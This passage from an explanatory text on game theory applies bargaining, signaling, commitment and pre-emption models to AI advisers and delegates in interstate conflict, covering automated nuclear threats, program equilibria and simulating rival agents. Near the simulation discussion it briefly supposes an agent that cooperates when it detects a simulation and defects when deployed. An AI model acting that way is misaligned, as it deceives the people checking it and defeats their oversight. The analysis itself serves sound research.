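| Only B | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Both sides | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If only B knows whether it is strong or weak, A gambles, as in Fearon's model. A demands 0.75, which B accepts if weak and rejects if strong.

If only A knows whether it is strong, war has a different cause, which is that a strong A can prove its strength only by making a demand that a weak A wouldn't copy. It demands 0.75, and B refuses 60% of the time, which leads to war. A strong A averages 0.63 from this demand. A weak A would average 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45 by making the same demand, but it can get 0.45 without any risk by asking for that amount openly, so it doesn't gain by bluffing.

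Leventoğlu finds that the state in charge stops taking risks once the informed side is likely enough to be strong, whichever side that is. The threshold probability is the gap between the two possible chances of winning, divided by the sum of that gap and the total cost of war. Here it is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. Above 0.6, an informed A makes the same moderate demand whether it is strong or weak, and B accepts.

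An AI system that tells A its true chance of winning can therefore prevent a war or cause one. If B already knows that chance, the system moves the two states from the third row of the table to the fourth. The risk of war falls from 50% to 0, and A's payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If neither side knows it, the system moves them from the first row to the second. The risk of war then rises from 0 to 30%, and A's payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.54, even though the system is perfectly accurate and loyal to A.

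A can't avoid the loss by promising to demand 0.60 whatever the system reports. Once A learns that it is strong, it prefers the risky demand, which is worth 0.63 to it, so B would take a demand of 0.60 as evidence that A is weak and refuse it. If B didn't know that A had the system, A could go on demanding 0.60 and B would accept, but A would gain nothing from the system.

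## Signals and commitments made through AI systems

When only A knew its own strength, a strong A could prove it by making a demand that a weak A wouldn't copy, but this demand led to war 60% of the time. Such a demand is a costly signal, an act that reveals something about a player's type because other types would lose too much by copying it. States also have less dangerous signals. They can also make commitments, which are binding restrictions on their own later choices. A commitment changes what others do if they can see it and believe it. AI systems give states new ways to send signals and make commitments.

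### When a signal separates the types

A rival can infer a state's type from its actions in a separating equilibrium, where different types act differently, but not in a pooling equilibrium, where all types act alike.

Suppose the defender in the border dispute can hold a large military exercise before the challenger decides whether to move, and the challenger has no adviser. As before, a firm defender loses 2 if the challenger moves, and a soft one loses 4. Holding the exercise lowers a firm defender's payoff by 1 and a soft one's by 5, because the soft defender's army is in worse shape. The firm defender holds the exercise, since it gives up 1 to avoid losing 2, but the soft defender doesn't, since it would give up 5 to avoid losing 4. The challenger stays out if it sees an exercise and moves if it doesn't.

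If the exercise lowers a soft defender's payoff by only 3, copying a firm defender becomes worthwhile. In one equilibrium, both types then hold the exercise. The challenger learns nothing from it and still thinks the defender is firm with probability 0.5, which is above its threshold of 0.4, so it stays out. Both types still have reason to hold the exercise if the challenger would take its absence as a sign of softness.

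An exercise that lowered both types' payoffs equally could not separate them. A soft defender would give up as much as 4 units of payoff to keep the challenger out, and a firm one only 2, so the soft type would be willing to run any exercise that the firm type would.

### Promising not to abuse a decisive advantage

This difficulty is greater when a state wants to reassure a rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show in advance that it would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage gained through AI, meaning a lasting ability to get its way in every area of power. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a foreign government that feared for its survival might start a preventive war anyway.

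Their game has two players, State A, which is about to gain the advantage, and State B, its rival. It goes as follows:

1. Chance makes A restrained or aggressive. Both states know the odds, but only A learns the result. A then chooses a signal of size m.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks, which ends the game, or waits.
3. If B waits, A gains the advantage and either exploits it or refrains.

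Each state loses c in a war. If A refrains, both get 0, apart from any loss from signaling. If A exploits its advantage, B loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive A gains V_D from doing so, while a restrained A gains nothing. To illustrate, let c = 3, V_D = 10 and V_B = 20. Without a signal, B attacks if the probability that A is aggressive is above 3/20, or 15%.

Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Quek:

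- tying hands, where A pays m only if it breaks its promise, for example through damage to its reputation after a public pledge;
- sunk costs, where A pays m at once, whatever it does later;
- installment costs, where A pays m later, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign base;
- reducible costs, where A pays m at once but recovers it by keeping its promise, as with a deposit.

The four games differ only in when A pays. An aggressive A gets:

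| Signal | If B attacks | If A exploits its advantage | If A refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | −3 | 10 − m | 0 |
| **Sunk costs** | −3 − m | 10 − m | −m |
| **Installment costs** | −3 | 10 − m | −m |
| **Reducible costs** | −3 − m | 10 − m | 0 |

For a restrained A, the 10 becomes 0.

Sunk costs and installment costs fail for the same reason as the equal-cost exercise. A restrained A would accept a cost of at most 3 to avoid a war that costs it 3. An aggressive A would accept up to 13, because it could also exploit its advantage afterwards. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive type therefore also deters the restrained one.

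Tying hands can work even though it doesn't reveal A's type. B would attack an aggressive A that revealed its type, leaving it with −3, but an aggressive A gets at least 0 by making the promise, so it promises too. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least V_D, here 10, even an aggressive A gains nothing by breaking it. Both types then promise and refrain, so B can safely wait without knowing which type it faces. With a penalty of 6, an aggressive A would still gain 4 by breaking its promise, and B would face the same problem as it did without the promise.

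A deposit of 10 has the same effect, and Patell and Guest think it is more promising than a pledge. Unlike a pledge, it doesn't rely on American voters punishing a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, or on other countries still being able to punish a state that has outgrown them.

Patell and Guest do find one case in which tying hands or a deposit separates the types. An aggressive A might fear that B would catch up and become dangerous if A left its advantage unused. If A expects to lose at least 3 this way and the penalty is at least 13, it prefers an immediate war to making the promise. B then learns A's type with certainty and attacks every aggressive A.

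### Why the promise is hard to believe

One of the two obstacles Patell and Guest name is the power shift problem. The penalty for breaking a promise must restrain a state that has become much richer and stronger since making it. A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed.

The type shift problem is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Leaders leave office, and those who remain may want more once dominance is within reach. If B thinks a restrained A will turn aggressive with probability p and then exploit its advantage, B's expected loss from waiting is pV_B, so it attacks if p is above c/V_B, again 15% with these numbers. Patell and Guest present this as a way the tying-hands equilibrium can break down. But the penalty in that equilibrium is already large enough to restrain an aggressive A, so a change of type matters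 only if the new leaders value dominance at more than the penalty, for example at 15 when the penalty is 10. The two problems are closely linked, since a large enough penalty would solve both.

A can reassure B more easily if B also doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or that A will be the one to get it. If B is sure of both, A has to bring B's estimate of the probability of abuse down to 15%. If B gives each a probability of 0.7, the overall danger is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times the probability of abuse, so B waits as long as that probability is below about 31%. A government that starts at 50% needs much less persuading to reach 31% than 15%. B may also expect to catch up within a few years, in which case the promise only has to hold until then.

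This argument depends on how much B values its survival. If B thought losing its independence would be a hundred times as bad as a preventive war, its overall threshold would be 1%. Even with the same doubts, it would attack once it put the probability of abuse above 2%.

Patell and Guest suggest several measures, some of which work through the AI systems themselves. For example, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. This is a weak signal, because training doesn't always make a model follow its specification, and anyone who has the model can cheaply retrain it. To treat it as a guarantee, B would also have to rule out secret systems without such a rule, which might require it to track computing hardware across the whole country.

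More ambitiously, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Because the chips would stay abroad indefinitely, the United States couldn't wait to get its deposit back and then attack. But a state with a decisive advantage might seize them. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons built so that they can fire only after an enemy attacks, which would give each side a reason to look for ways to fool the sensors. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to them today.

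### Handing the decision to a tougher delegate

A state can also use an AI delegate to commit itself to a threat. In the bargaining example, a weak B puts the cost of war at 0.3 and expects only 0.2 from fighting. If A knows this, it demands 0.8 and leaves B with 0.2.

Now suppose B hands the decision to a delegate that counts the cost of war as 0.1, and A can see this. The delegate will fight over any demand above 0.6, so A demands 0.6 and B gets 0.4. B has gained 0.2 without fighting by appointing a delegate that misjudges B's interests.

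B could go further and choose a delegate that counts war as a benefit of slightly less than 0.1. A expects 0.4 from war, so it will accept any settlement that gives it more, and the delegate would get B almost 0.6. Citizens in Jackson and Morelli's model choose a biased leader for the same reason.

A can make commitments too. If it has already bound itself to take no less than 0.7, B's delegate will refuse everything A is able to offer. With A's payoff first, the possibilities are:

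| | A stays free | A binds itself to take at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **B decides for itself** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **B uses the tough delegate** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2 |

In the bottom right cell, the two states fight. Both would have done better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8, but their commitments leave no split that both can accept.

With these payoffs, B risks nothing by using the delegate, because A would leave it only 0.2 anyway. A should expect this and not bind itself, so war comes only if A binds itself before it learns of the delegate. If the states would otherwise have split the territory evenly, the choice would be harder, because each would want to be the only one to bind itself, just as each country wanted to be the only one to mobilise in the game at the start.

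### When the rival can't see the settings

If A can't see how B has set its delegate, its demand can't depend on the settings, and B can't lower the demand by making them tougher. The settings now affect only how the delegate responds. Compare the tough delegate with a loyal one that counts war at its true cost of 0.3:

| A's demand | B's payoff with a loyal delegate | B's payoff with a tough delegate |
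|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **0.8** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

B never does worse with the loyal delegate and sometimes does better, so A has good reason to expect a loyal delegate and demand 0.8. B then gains nothing from delegating.

In another equilibrium, however, A expects a tough delegate and demands 0.6. B then has no reason to change the settings, because they make no difference at 0.6. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out the soft defender's empty threat in the border dispute, but it allows the tough delegate's threat, because a machine with tough settings really would fight. The equilibrium is fragile, though, because B does strictly better with the loyal delegate if there is any chance that A will demand 0.7.

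B can't solve the problem by announcing its delegate's settings, because it would claim to have a tough delegate whatever it had installed. B might do better with a commercial system whose aggressive default settings were well known, provided A believed B could not change them.

### Would anyone believe an automated nuclear threat?

The most extreme commitment of this kind would be a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. The Soviet Union came close to one with a system called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an official in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

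A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that automation makes such threats more credible because the consequences don't affect what a computer does unless somebody programs it to take them into account. They tested this in three survey experiments in Britain.

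In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied the threat, and said whether Britain should help NATO do so.

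| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated chance of nuclear use** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| **Support for crossing the line** | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| **Estimated risk of an accidental launch** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

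In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it wasn't. Overall support for crossing it stayed between 42% and 47%. The first survey included a sentence emphasizing that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later surveys to make the test harder.

The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet they were more willing to back down when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make retreat easier to justify to voters. Either explanation is possible, but neither supports the original argument that automation works by making the threat more believable. Each politician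 also saw both versions, so some may have answered differently because they noticed what had changed.

In every version of the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on. The experiments therefore correspond to the case in which A can see the delegate's settings. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), that this visibility would be very hard to achieve. A government would be highly unlikely to share the system's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders dislike giving up control, so rivals might doubt that they had given it up. And if automation brings an advantage, leaders have a reason to pretend that they have automated.

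They reply that a rival may back down even if it isn't certain the machine exists, and that leaders can stake their reputations by announcing it publicly. That seems plausible, given what is at risk. But the surveys didn't vary how sure respondents were that the system was on, so they provide no direct evidence for this claim.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

The commitments described so far are rigid, so two of them can conflict. Computer programs could make more flexible ones. Suppose each delegate in the alert game can read the other's code and follows the rule "stay normal if the other delegate's code is identical to mine, and otherwise raise the alert". Both stay normal, and each state gets 3 instead of 1. A state that submitted a different program would face a delegate on alert and get at most 1, so neither state has a reason to switch. The computer scientist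 Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of solution a program equilibrium.

That game has no hidden types. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) extend the idea to games with hidden types. Players use devices that can make both their actions and their disclosure of private information depend on what the other side has committed to. The paper illustrates the benefit with a country that could avoid war by proving its strength, but could prove it only by letting in inspectors who would also discover its weak point.

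The story can be adapted to the bargaining example. Let B be tough with probability 0.4. A then demands 0.8, which gives it 0.64 on average and leads to war whenever B is tough. Inspectors could confirm that B is tough, but they would also learn which of two sites houses its command bunker. A could then attack the bunker, in which case A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.2. Without an inspection, A leaves both sites alone because it would lose 0.15 by attacking the wrong one. If a tough B lets the inspectors in, A demands 0.6 and attacks the bunker, which leaves B with 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. B can get 0.4 by fighting, so it refuses the inspection and the two go to war.

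Now let each side act through a program that the other can read. A's program promises to demand 0.55 from a tough B and 0.8 from a weak one, and to leave the bunker alone. B's program allows the inspection only if A's program contains these promises. The results are:

| | Without the programs | With the programs |
|---|---|---|
| **Tough B's payoff** | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| **Weak B's payoff** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
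| **A's average payoff** | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| **Risk of war** | 40% | 0 |

Under Fey and Ramsay's theorem, a tough B can do better than a weak B only if there is some risk of war. The theorem doesn't apply here because a weak B can't fake the inspection.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such devices, the players can reach in equilibrium any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each type at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to punish it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If one player submits a different device, the others withhold their information from it and carry out the punishment.

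Requiring identical code would be impractical for rival states, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that simulate each other. Each cooperates if the other does. Because each simulation includes a simulation of the other program, this could go on forever, so each program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. A player can then gain at most ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) times the highest payoff in the game by cheating, or about 2% of that payoff when ε = 0.01.

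All this requires a great deal of verification:

- Each side must be able to prove its type, and must be unable to fake the proof.
- Each side must be able to check that the code it reads really controls the other's actions.
- Reading the code must not reveal private information before the conditions for disclosure are met.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the two AI systems could inspect each other inside a sealed computer, which would erase everything if a copy tried to pass on information that the other side had withheld. They say that no current institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment power this requires. Systems developed separately may also be unable to interpret each other's commitments.

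Rival states face a further difficulty because a program that commits A not to attack the bunker doesn't control A's air force. B would have to verify that nothing else under A's control could carry out the attack, which is the same problem as ruling out secret AI systems.

### Paying to look inside the other side's agent

A more modest possibility is that only one side can examine the other's agent, and must pay to do so. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of an investor, Alice, who can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. If Alice has no way to examine the AI, she keeps her money.

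Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run a copy of the company's AI and see what it will do. She can't do this every time in equilibrium. If she did, the company would always cooperate, so she would do better to save the fee and trust the AI blindly, and then the company would defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, both sides randomise. The company defects 7% of the time, while Alice runs the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. Blind trust and simulation each earn her $16,250 on average, and the company averages $25,000, so both are better off than with no deal. No deal is also still an equilibrium.

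Making checks cheaper doesn't lead Alice to check more often, because how often she checks depends on how tempted the company is to defect, and the fee doesn't affect that. Instead, the company defects less often. If the fee falls to $1,000, it defects only 1% of the time. An analyst therefore couldn't judge whether cheaper inspection of military AI was working by counting inspections.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation helps only the side that simulates. Simulation can also hurt the side that uses it, as in the delegation example, where seeing B's settings lowered A's payoff by 0.2. It can hurt both sides if cooperation depends on keeping something private. For example, if A could predict where B's delegate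 would send its missile submarines, B might refuse any agreement that gave A access to the delegate.

These results assume that simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do. But if an AI bases its choice on random numbers that the other side can't predict, simulation reveals only the probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can remove the benefit of simulation. In the paper's trust game, Alice decides whether to trust a robot that Bob sends. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each player gets 20. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gets 100. Simulating the robot first lowers Alice's payoff by 2. Once she has simulated it, she will trust it if it cooperates more than five times in six, because her expected payoff from trusting it is then positive. Bob therefore has no reason to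 send a robot much more reliable than that. But trusting such a robot earns Alice almost nothing, which doesn't make up for the 2 she loses by simulating it, so she neither simulates the robot nor trusts it.

Giving Alice a cautious option can save the deal. Suppose she can trust Bob partially, gaining 10 if his robot cooperates and losing 25 if it defects. Bob gets 10 if it cooperates and 25 if it defects. If his robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she now prefers partial trust to full trust, which Bob doesn't want. In the resulting equilibrium, he sends an 88% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice looks about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17. States often have options like this, such as withdrawing only some of their troops.

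This kind of simulation also preserves some privacy, since it would reveal the odds of each submarine route but not which one the delegate will pick. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that it can't make both sides better off if the simulated agent sees the other side's move before choosing its own. That is a serious limitation in a crisis, where delegates will often be reacting to what the other side has just done.

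Both papers also assume that the agent behaves the same way in a simulation as in reality. An agent that could recognise a simulation might cooperate there and defect when deployed.

### Bargaining without an assumed equilibrium

If B uses a tough delegate and A promises to take at least 0.7, the result is not an equilibrium, because A would have done better by making no promise. It can still happen if A guesses wrong about B's delegate.

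DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, allows for such mistakes. It divides the interaction between two AI agents into two phases. In the first, each agent can commit to restrictions on how it will bargain, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. This phase ends when each knows the single program that the other has committed to. In the second, the programs exchange demands and plans for what each will do if the talks fail. If the demands are incompatible, both carry out those plans.

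In one example, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other side would give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two sides disagree. In the bargaining example, two such programs could agree on an even split, which both sides prefer to war. But the model does not ensure that both sides will choose such programs, or that either will predict the other correctly.

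An agent in this model may also have a reason to avoid information. If A makes itself unable to learn about B's delegate, and B knows this, B can no longer lower A's demand by making the delegate tougher. A can then hope to get 0.8 instead of 0.6. But if B has already installed the tough delegate, or doesn't believe that A has stopped looking, A's demand of 0.8 starts a war. DiGiovanni notes that both sides may try this at once.

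Because the model drops the equilibrium assumption, it doesn't predict how often bargaining will fail. It also assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. DiGiovanni accepts that real agents will have private information, but doesn't expect it to change which ways of preventing conflict are most promising. This expectation is doubtful for rival states, since in Fearon's model a single hidden fact about B's costs is enough to cause a war without any commitments.

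## Fear of attack, accidents and beliefs about beliefs

In Fearon's model, war starts because one state demands more than the other will concede. But two states content with what they have can also go to war if each would rather strike first than be struck. This is known as the Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who argued that a few people who enjoy conquest are enough to make everyone else aggressive in self-defence. Such a war is pre-emptive because it comes from fear of an immediate attack, whereas a preventive war, like the one Patell and Guest worry about, comes from fear of a long-term shift in power.

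### How fear spreads

Suppose two states must each decide whether to strike or hold, without knowing what the other has decided. A state's payoffs are:

| | The other holds | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **It strikes** | −k | −6 |
| **It holds** | 0 | −10 |

Here k is what the state loses by striking a rival that is holding. Only the state itself knows its k, and a negative k means that it wants to attack. If r is the probability that the other side strikes, striking is worth −k(1 − r) − 6r and holding is worth −10r. A state therefore strikes when

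k < 4r/(1 − r).

Let k be equally likely to take any value from −0.2 to 1.8. One state in ten has a negative k and strikes whatever it expects the other to do. Every other state must therefore put r, the chance that the other strikes, at 10% or more. At 10%, a state does better to strike if its k is below 0.44, which is true of 32% of states. But if r is 32%, the threshold is 1.9, which is above the highest possible k, so every state strikes. There is an 81% chance that neither state would have attacked if it were sure the other wouldn't, but they still go to war and each gets −6.

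Fear can also stop spreading early. If k is spread from −0.2 to 9.8, only 2% of states want to attack. They frighten a few others, which raises r to 2.8%, then 3.2%, and eventually about 3.4%. The chance that neither side strikes is then 93%. However, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone strikes, because a state that is sure of being attacked prefers a payoff of −6 to one of −10. If both sides start with an estimate of r below about 59%, further reasoning brings it towards 3.4%, but if they start above that, their fears grow until both strike. An analyst can't tell from the model alone which equilibrium to expect.

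Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved the general result for two governments deciding whether to buy new weapons. A government that arms pays a private cost c whatever the other does. It loses d if it stays unarmed while the other arms, and gains a small amount μ if it alone arms. Every possible c is below d, so everyone wants to arm against an armed rival. If F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is below c, everyone arms whenever

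F(c) · d ≥ c for every possible c.

This holds however small μ is. Let c be spread evenly from 0 to 5, with d = 10 and μ = 0.02. Only 0.4% of governments would arm against a rival they knew to be unarmed, but fear raises the share that arms from 0.4% to 1.2%, 2.8%, 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and then 100%. When costs are spread evenly in this game, the share never stops rising partway. In the attack example, the rise stopped at 3.4% because k matters only if the other side holds, so fear has little effect until r is fairly high. In the arms game, the rise can stop partway only if governments with low costs are rare enough.

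### Talking, and visibly not mobilising

It isn't obvious that talking could help, since every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and would say whatever achieved that. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which talk works. Each government first calls itself a hawk or a dove, at no cost. With the numbers above, it goes like this:

- The 5% of governments with the lowest costs say "dove" and arm anyway.
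- The next 7% say "hawk". They arm if the other says "dove", but not if it also says "hawk".
- The remaining 88% say "dove" and stay unarmed if the other says "dove" too. If it says "hawk", they arm.

The governments in the middle care most about matching what their rival does. Saying "hawk" provokes most rivals into arming, but it means these governments always know what to expect. It also separates them from the governments that say "dove", so the peaceful majority no longer has to worry about them and the chain of fear breaks. The chance that neither side arms rises from 0 to 78%.

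Trusting a state that appears to be a dove is still risky. In 1935 Britain signed a naval accord that limited Germany's fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but Hitler had no intention of keeping to it. Baliga and Sjöström also warn that their result doesn't apply to decisions to attack when striking first gives a large advantage, because most states would then strike even a rival they trusted.

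A state can reassure a rival more effectively by showing that it is unable to attack than by talking. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that a military build-up can give rivals good reason for fear even when nobody is biased, and that states seeking only security can sometimes reassure others by not building. Baliga and Sjöström's survey *Causes of War* (2024) adds a version of this to their attack game. Each state first decides whether to mobilise, the other sees its decision, and only a mobilised state can strike.

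In the example where everyone struck, this cuts the risk of war from 100% to about 19%. A state that doesn't mobilise loses 10 if its rival is one of the 10% that want to attack, so it loses 1 on average. If everyone else mobilised and struck, it would lose 6 by joining them. In equilibrium, only one state in six mobilises. A binding treaty would reduce the risk further. If both sides must hold once both have signed, and both will strike if either refuses to sign, even the states that want to attack will sign, because they prefer 0 to −6.

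Mobilisation used to involve millions of reservists and thousands of trains, so other states could easily see it. Germany's war plan in 1914 required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could finish mobilising. Germany therefore couldn't ignore Russia's mobilisation, and it attacked France despite Russian assurances. A state whose forces rely on software may be ready to attack at all times without looking any different from one that isn't, in which case it can't reassure others by not mobilising.

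Third parties can make the fear worse. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, add an extremist in country A who wants A to attack, knows A's private cost of attacking, and can make a public provocation. Suppose each state's cost of attacking is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a state that holds loses 8 if attacked, and a state that attacks one that holds gains 1 before subtracting its cost. Both states then attack 11% of the time without the extremist and 39% of the time with the extremist. The extremist provokes B only when A is undecided, because B's alarm will then push A into attacking. B is also alarmed when the extremist stays silent, since A may already be aggressive enough to attack without being pushed. Neither state can safely ignore the provocation if it expects the other to react. The extremist has to know how close A is to attacking, and good AI analysis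 could provide that information.

### What AI could change

AI could affect the gain from moving first, the time available to check a warning, and each side's estimate of r.

In the attack example, moving first matters because a state loses 10 if it is struck while holding and 6 if both strike. Suppose AI makes surprise attacks more damaging, so that the loss of 10 grows while everything else stays the same. With k spread from −0.2 to 9.8, the results are:

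| Loss if struck while holding | Share that strikes in the calmest equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 3.4% |
| 12 | 5.5% |
| 13 | 8.5% |
| 14 | 100% |

The calm equilibrium disappears when the loss exceeds about 13.4. An analyst who extrapolated from the change between losses of 8 and 12 would miss this.

A change in the first-mover advantage can also reverse how the other side responds to aggression. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that aggression makes the other side more aggressive when the first-mover advantage is large and the losses from conflict are small. Otherwise, it makes the other side more likely to back down. If a new weapon increases the first-mover advantage, a policy of showing strength that used to work could therefore backfire.

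Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, argues that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war. In the bargaining example with a tough B, both sides prefer any split between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. If striking first raised a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.55, that range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.55. It would vanish only if the chance rose to 0.6. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) disputes that a greater offensive advantage always makes states worse off. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much stronger, but as the offensive advantage grows, their welfare first falls and then rises.

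Time to check matters because most warnings of rare events are false. Suppose r is 3.4%, and a warning system detects 90% of real attacks but also raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no attack. After a warning, the probability of a real attack is only 39%, but that is enough to make the 27% of states with k below 2.5 strike. If there is time for a second, independent check of the same quality and it finds nothing, the probability drops to 6% and fewer than 5% of states strike. These figures assume that a state can still launch its forces after a warning. AI could allow time for a second check by analysing data faster, or leave no time for one by making weapons faster. A second check by the same model on the same data would be useless, because it would repeat the first one's mistakes.

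Suppose the AI advisers on both sides estimate r at 20%, when its value in the calm equilibrium is 3.4%. At first, 12% of states would strike. If both sides then revised their estimates to match, the share would fall to 7%, then 5%, and on towards 3.4%. But if the advisers estimated r at 70%, 95% of states would strike at first, and each revision would raise the share further. Rival governments that buy similar systems could easily make the same error at the same time.

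Accurate information can be dangerous too. In another model from *The Hobbesian Trap*, a small country may or may not have weapons of mass destruction, and it faces a major power that is either greedy or fearful. A greedy power attacks if it thinks the country is probably unarmed, and a fearful one attacks if it thinks the country is probably armed. Say the greedy power attacks when the probability of weapons is below 0.3, and the fearful one when it is above 0.6. A country that keeps the probability at 0.3 and reveals nothing is safe from both. Now suppose AI surveillance reveals the truth, and the power is greedy with probability 0.4. The country is then attacked 60% of the time if it is armed and 40% of the time if it isn't, so the overall risk rises from 0 to 46%. The lowest it could get this risk is 40%, by giving up its weapons programme. The argument depends on the country not knowing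 which kind of power it faces, because if it knew, it would reveal whatever would keep it safe.

### Accidents

A state may also attack by accident. Thomas Schelling pointed out that if each side knows the other might attack because of a false alarm, each has more reason to attack first, and fear can spread as it does when some states are aggressive.

In the attack example, let k run from 0.2 to 1.8, so that no state wants to attack. Without accidents, both sides could safely hold. Suppose, however, that each state's AI delegate might strike by mistake. If the chance of this is 4%, the threshold for striking is 0.17, and nobody strikes on purpose. If it is 5%, the threshold is 0.21, which is just high enough to make the least reluctant states strike. Their strikes frighten others, and eventually everyone attacks. A small loss of reliability can thus turn an occasional accident into certain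 war. Talking won't help, as Baliga and Sjöström note, because the problem is the warning system or the delegate, not doubt about what anyone wants.

Most accidents would be smaller, such as a drone that strays across a border. The rival sees the drone but not the reason it crossed, so it has to treat the crossing as a possible signal. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour is aggressive. An aggressive neighbour would send a drone across half the time. A peaceful one would never do so on purpose, but its delegate does it by mistake 5% of the time. After a crossing, the probability that the neighbour is aggressive is

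0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 53%.

If the delegate made this mistake only 0.5% of the time, the probability would be 92%. Better engineering makes accidents rarer, but it also makes each remaining accident look more deliberate. A government that boasts about the reliability of its systems will find it especially hard to persuade anyone that an incident was a malfunction.

An apology is cheap talk, since an aggressive state would apologise too. If the rival excused every crossing, an aggressive state could send a drone every time. A peaceful state needs a costly signal, such as grounding all its drones for a month. Suppose this lowers a peaceful state's payoff by 1 and an aggressive state's by 5, because the aggressive state would miss its chance to attack, while being treated as hostile lowers either state's payoff by 3. Only the peaceful state would then ground its drones, so the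 rival could believe the signal. Governments would do well to work out such measures in advance and could test them in wargames that include simulated accidents.

### Risk that nobody fully controls

In brinkmanship, a state deliberately creates a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, hoping the other side will back down first. A sane leader would not choose nuclear war over a disputed island but might accept a 5% risk of it. Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) models such a crisis as a game in which states that can destroy each other take turns bargaining, each unsure of the other's resolve.

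Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that the less resolute state sometimes prevails in brinkmanship, and that some states are more likely to escalate if their adversary has more resolve. He also found that when both sides are uncertain, a state may even become less likely to prevail as its own resolve grows.

A much simpler game than Powell's shows how the weaker side can win. A challenger has made a demand. The defender can concede or escalate, and escalating carries a 10% risk of war. If the defender escalates and there is no war, the challenger can concede or escalate, this time with a 30% risk. If the challenger escalates and there is still no war, the defender can concede or escalate one last time, again with a 30% risk. If the defender escalates and war is avoided again, the challenger must concede. Prevailing is worth 10 and conceding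 is worth 0. War is worth −20 to the challenger, −5 to a resolute defender and −50 to an irresolute one. The defender is equally likely to be either type, and the challenger doesn't know which.

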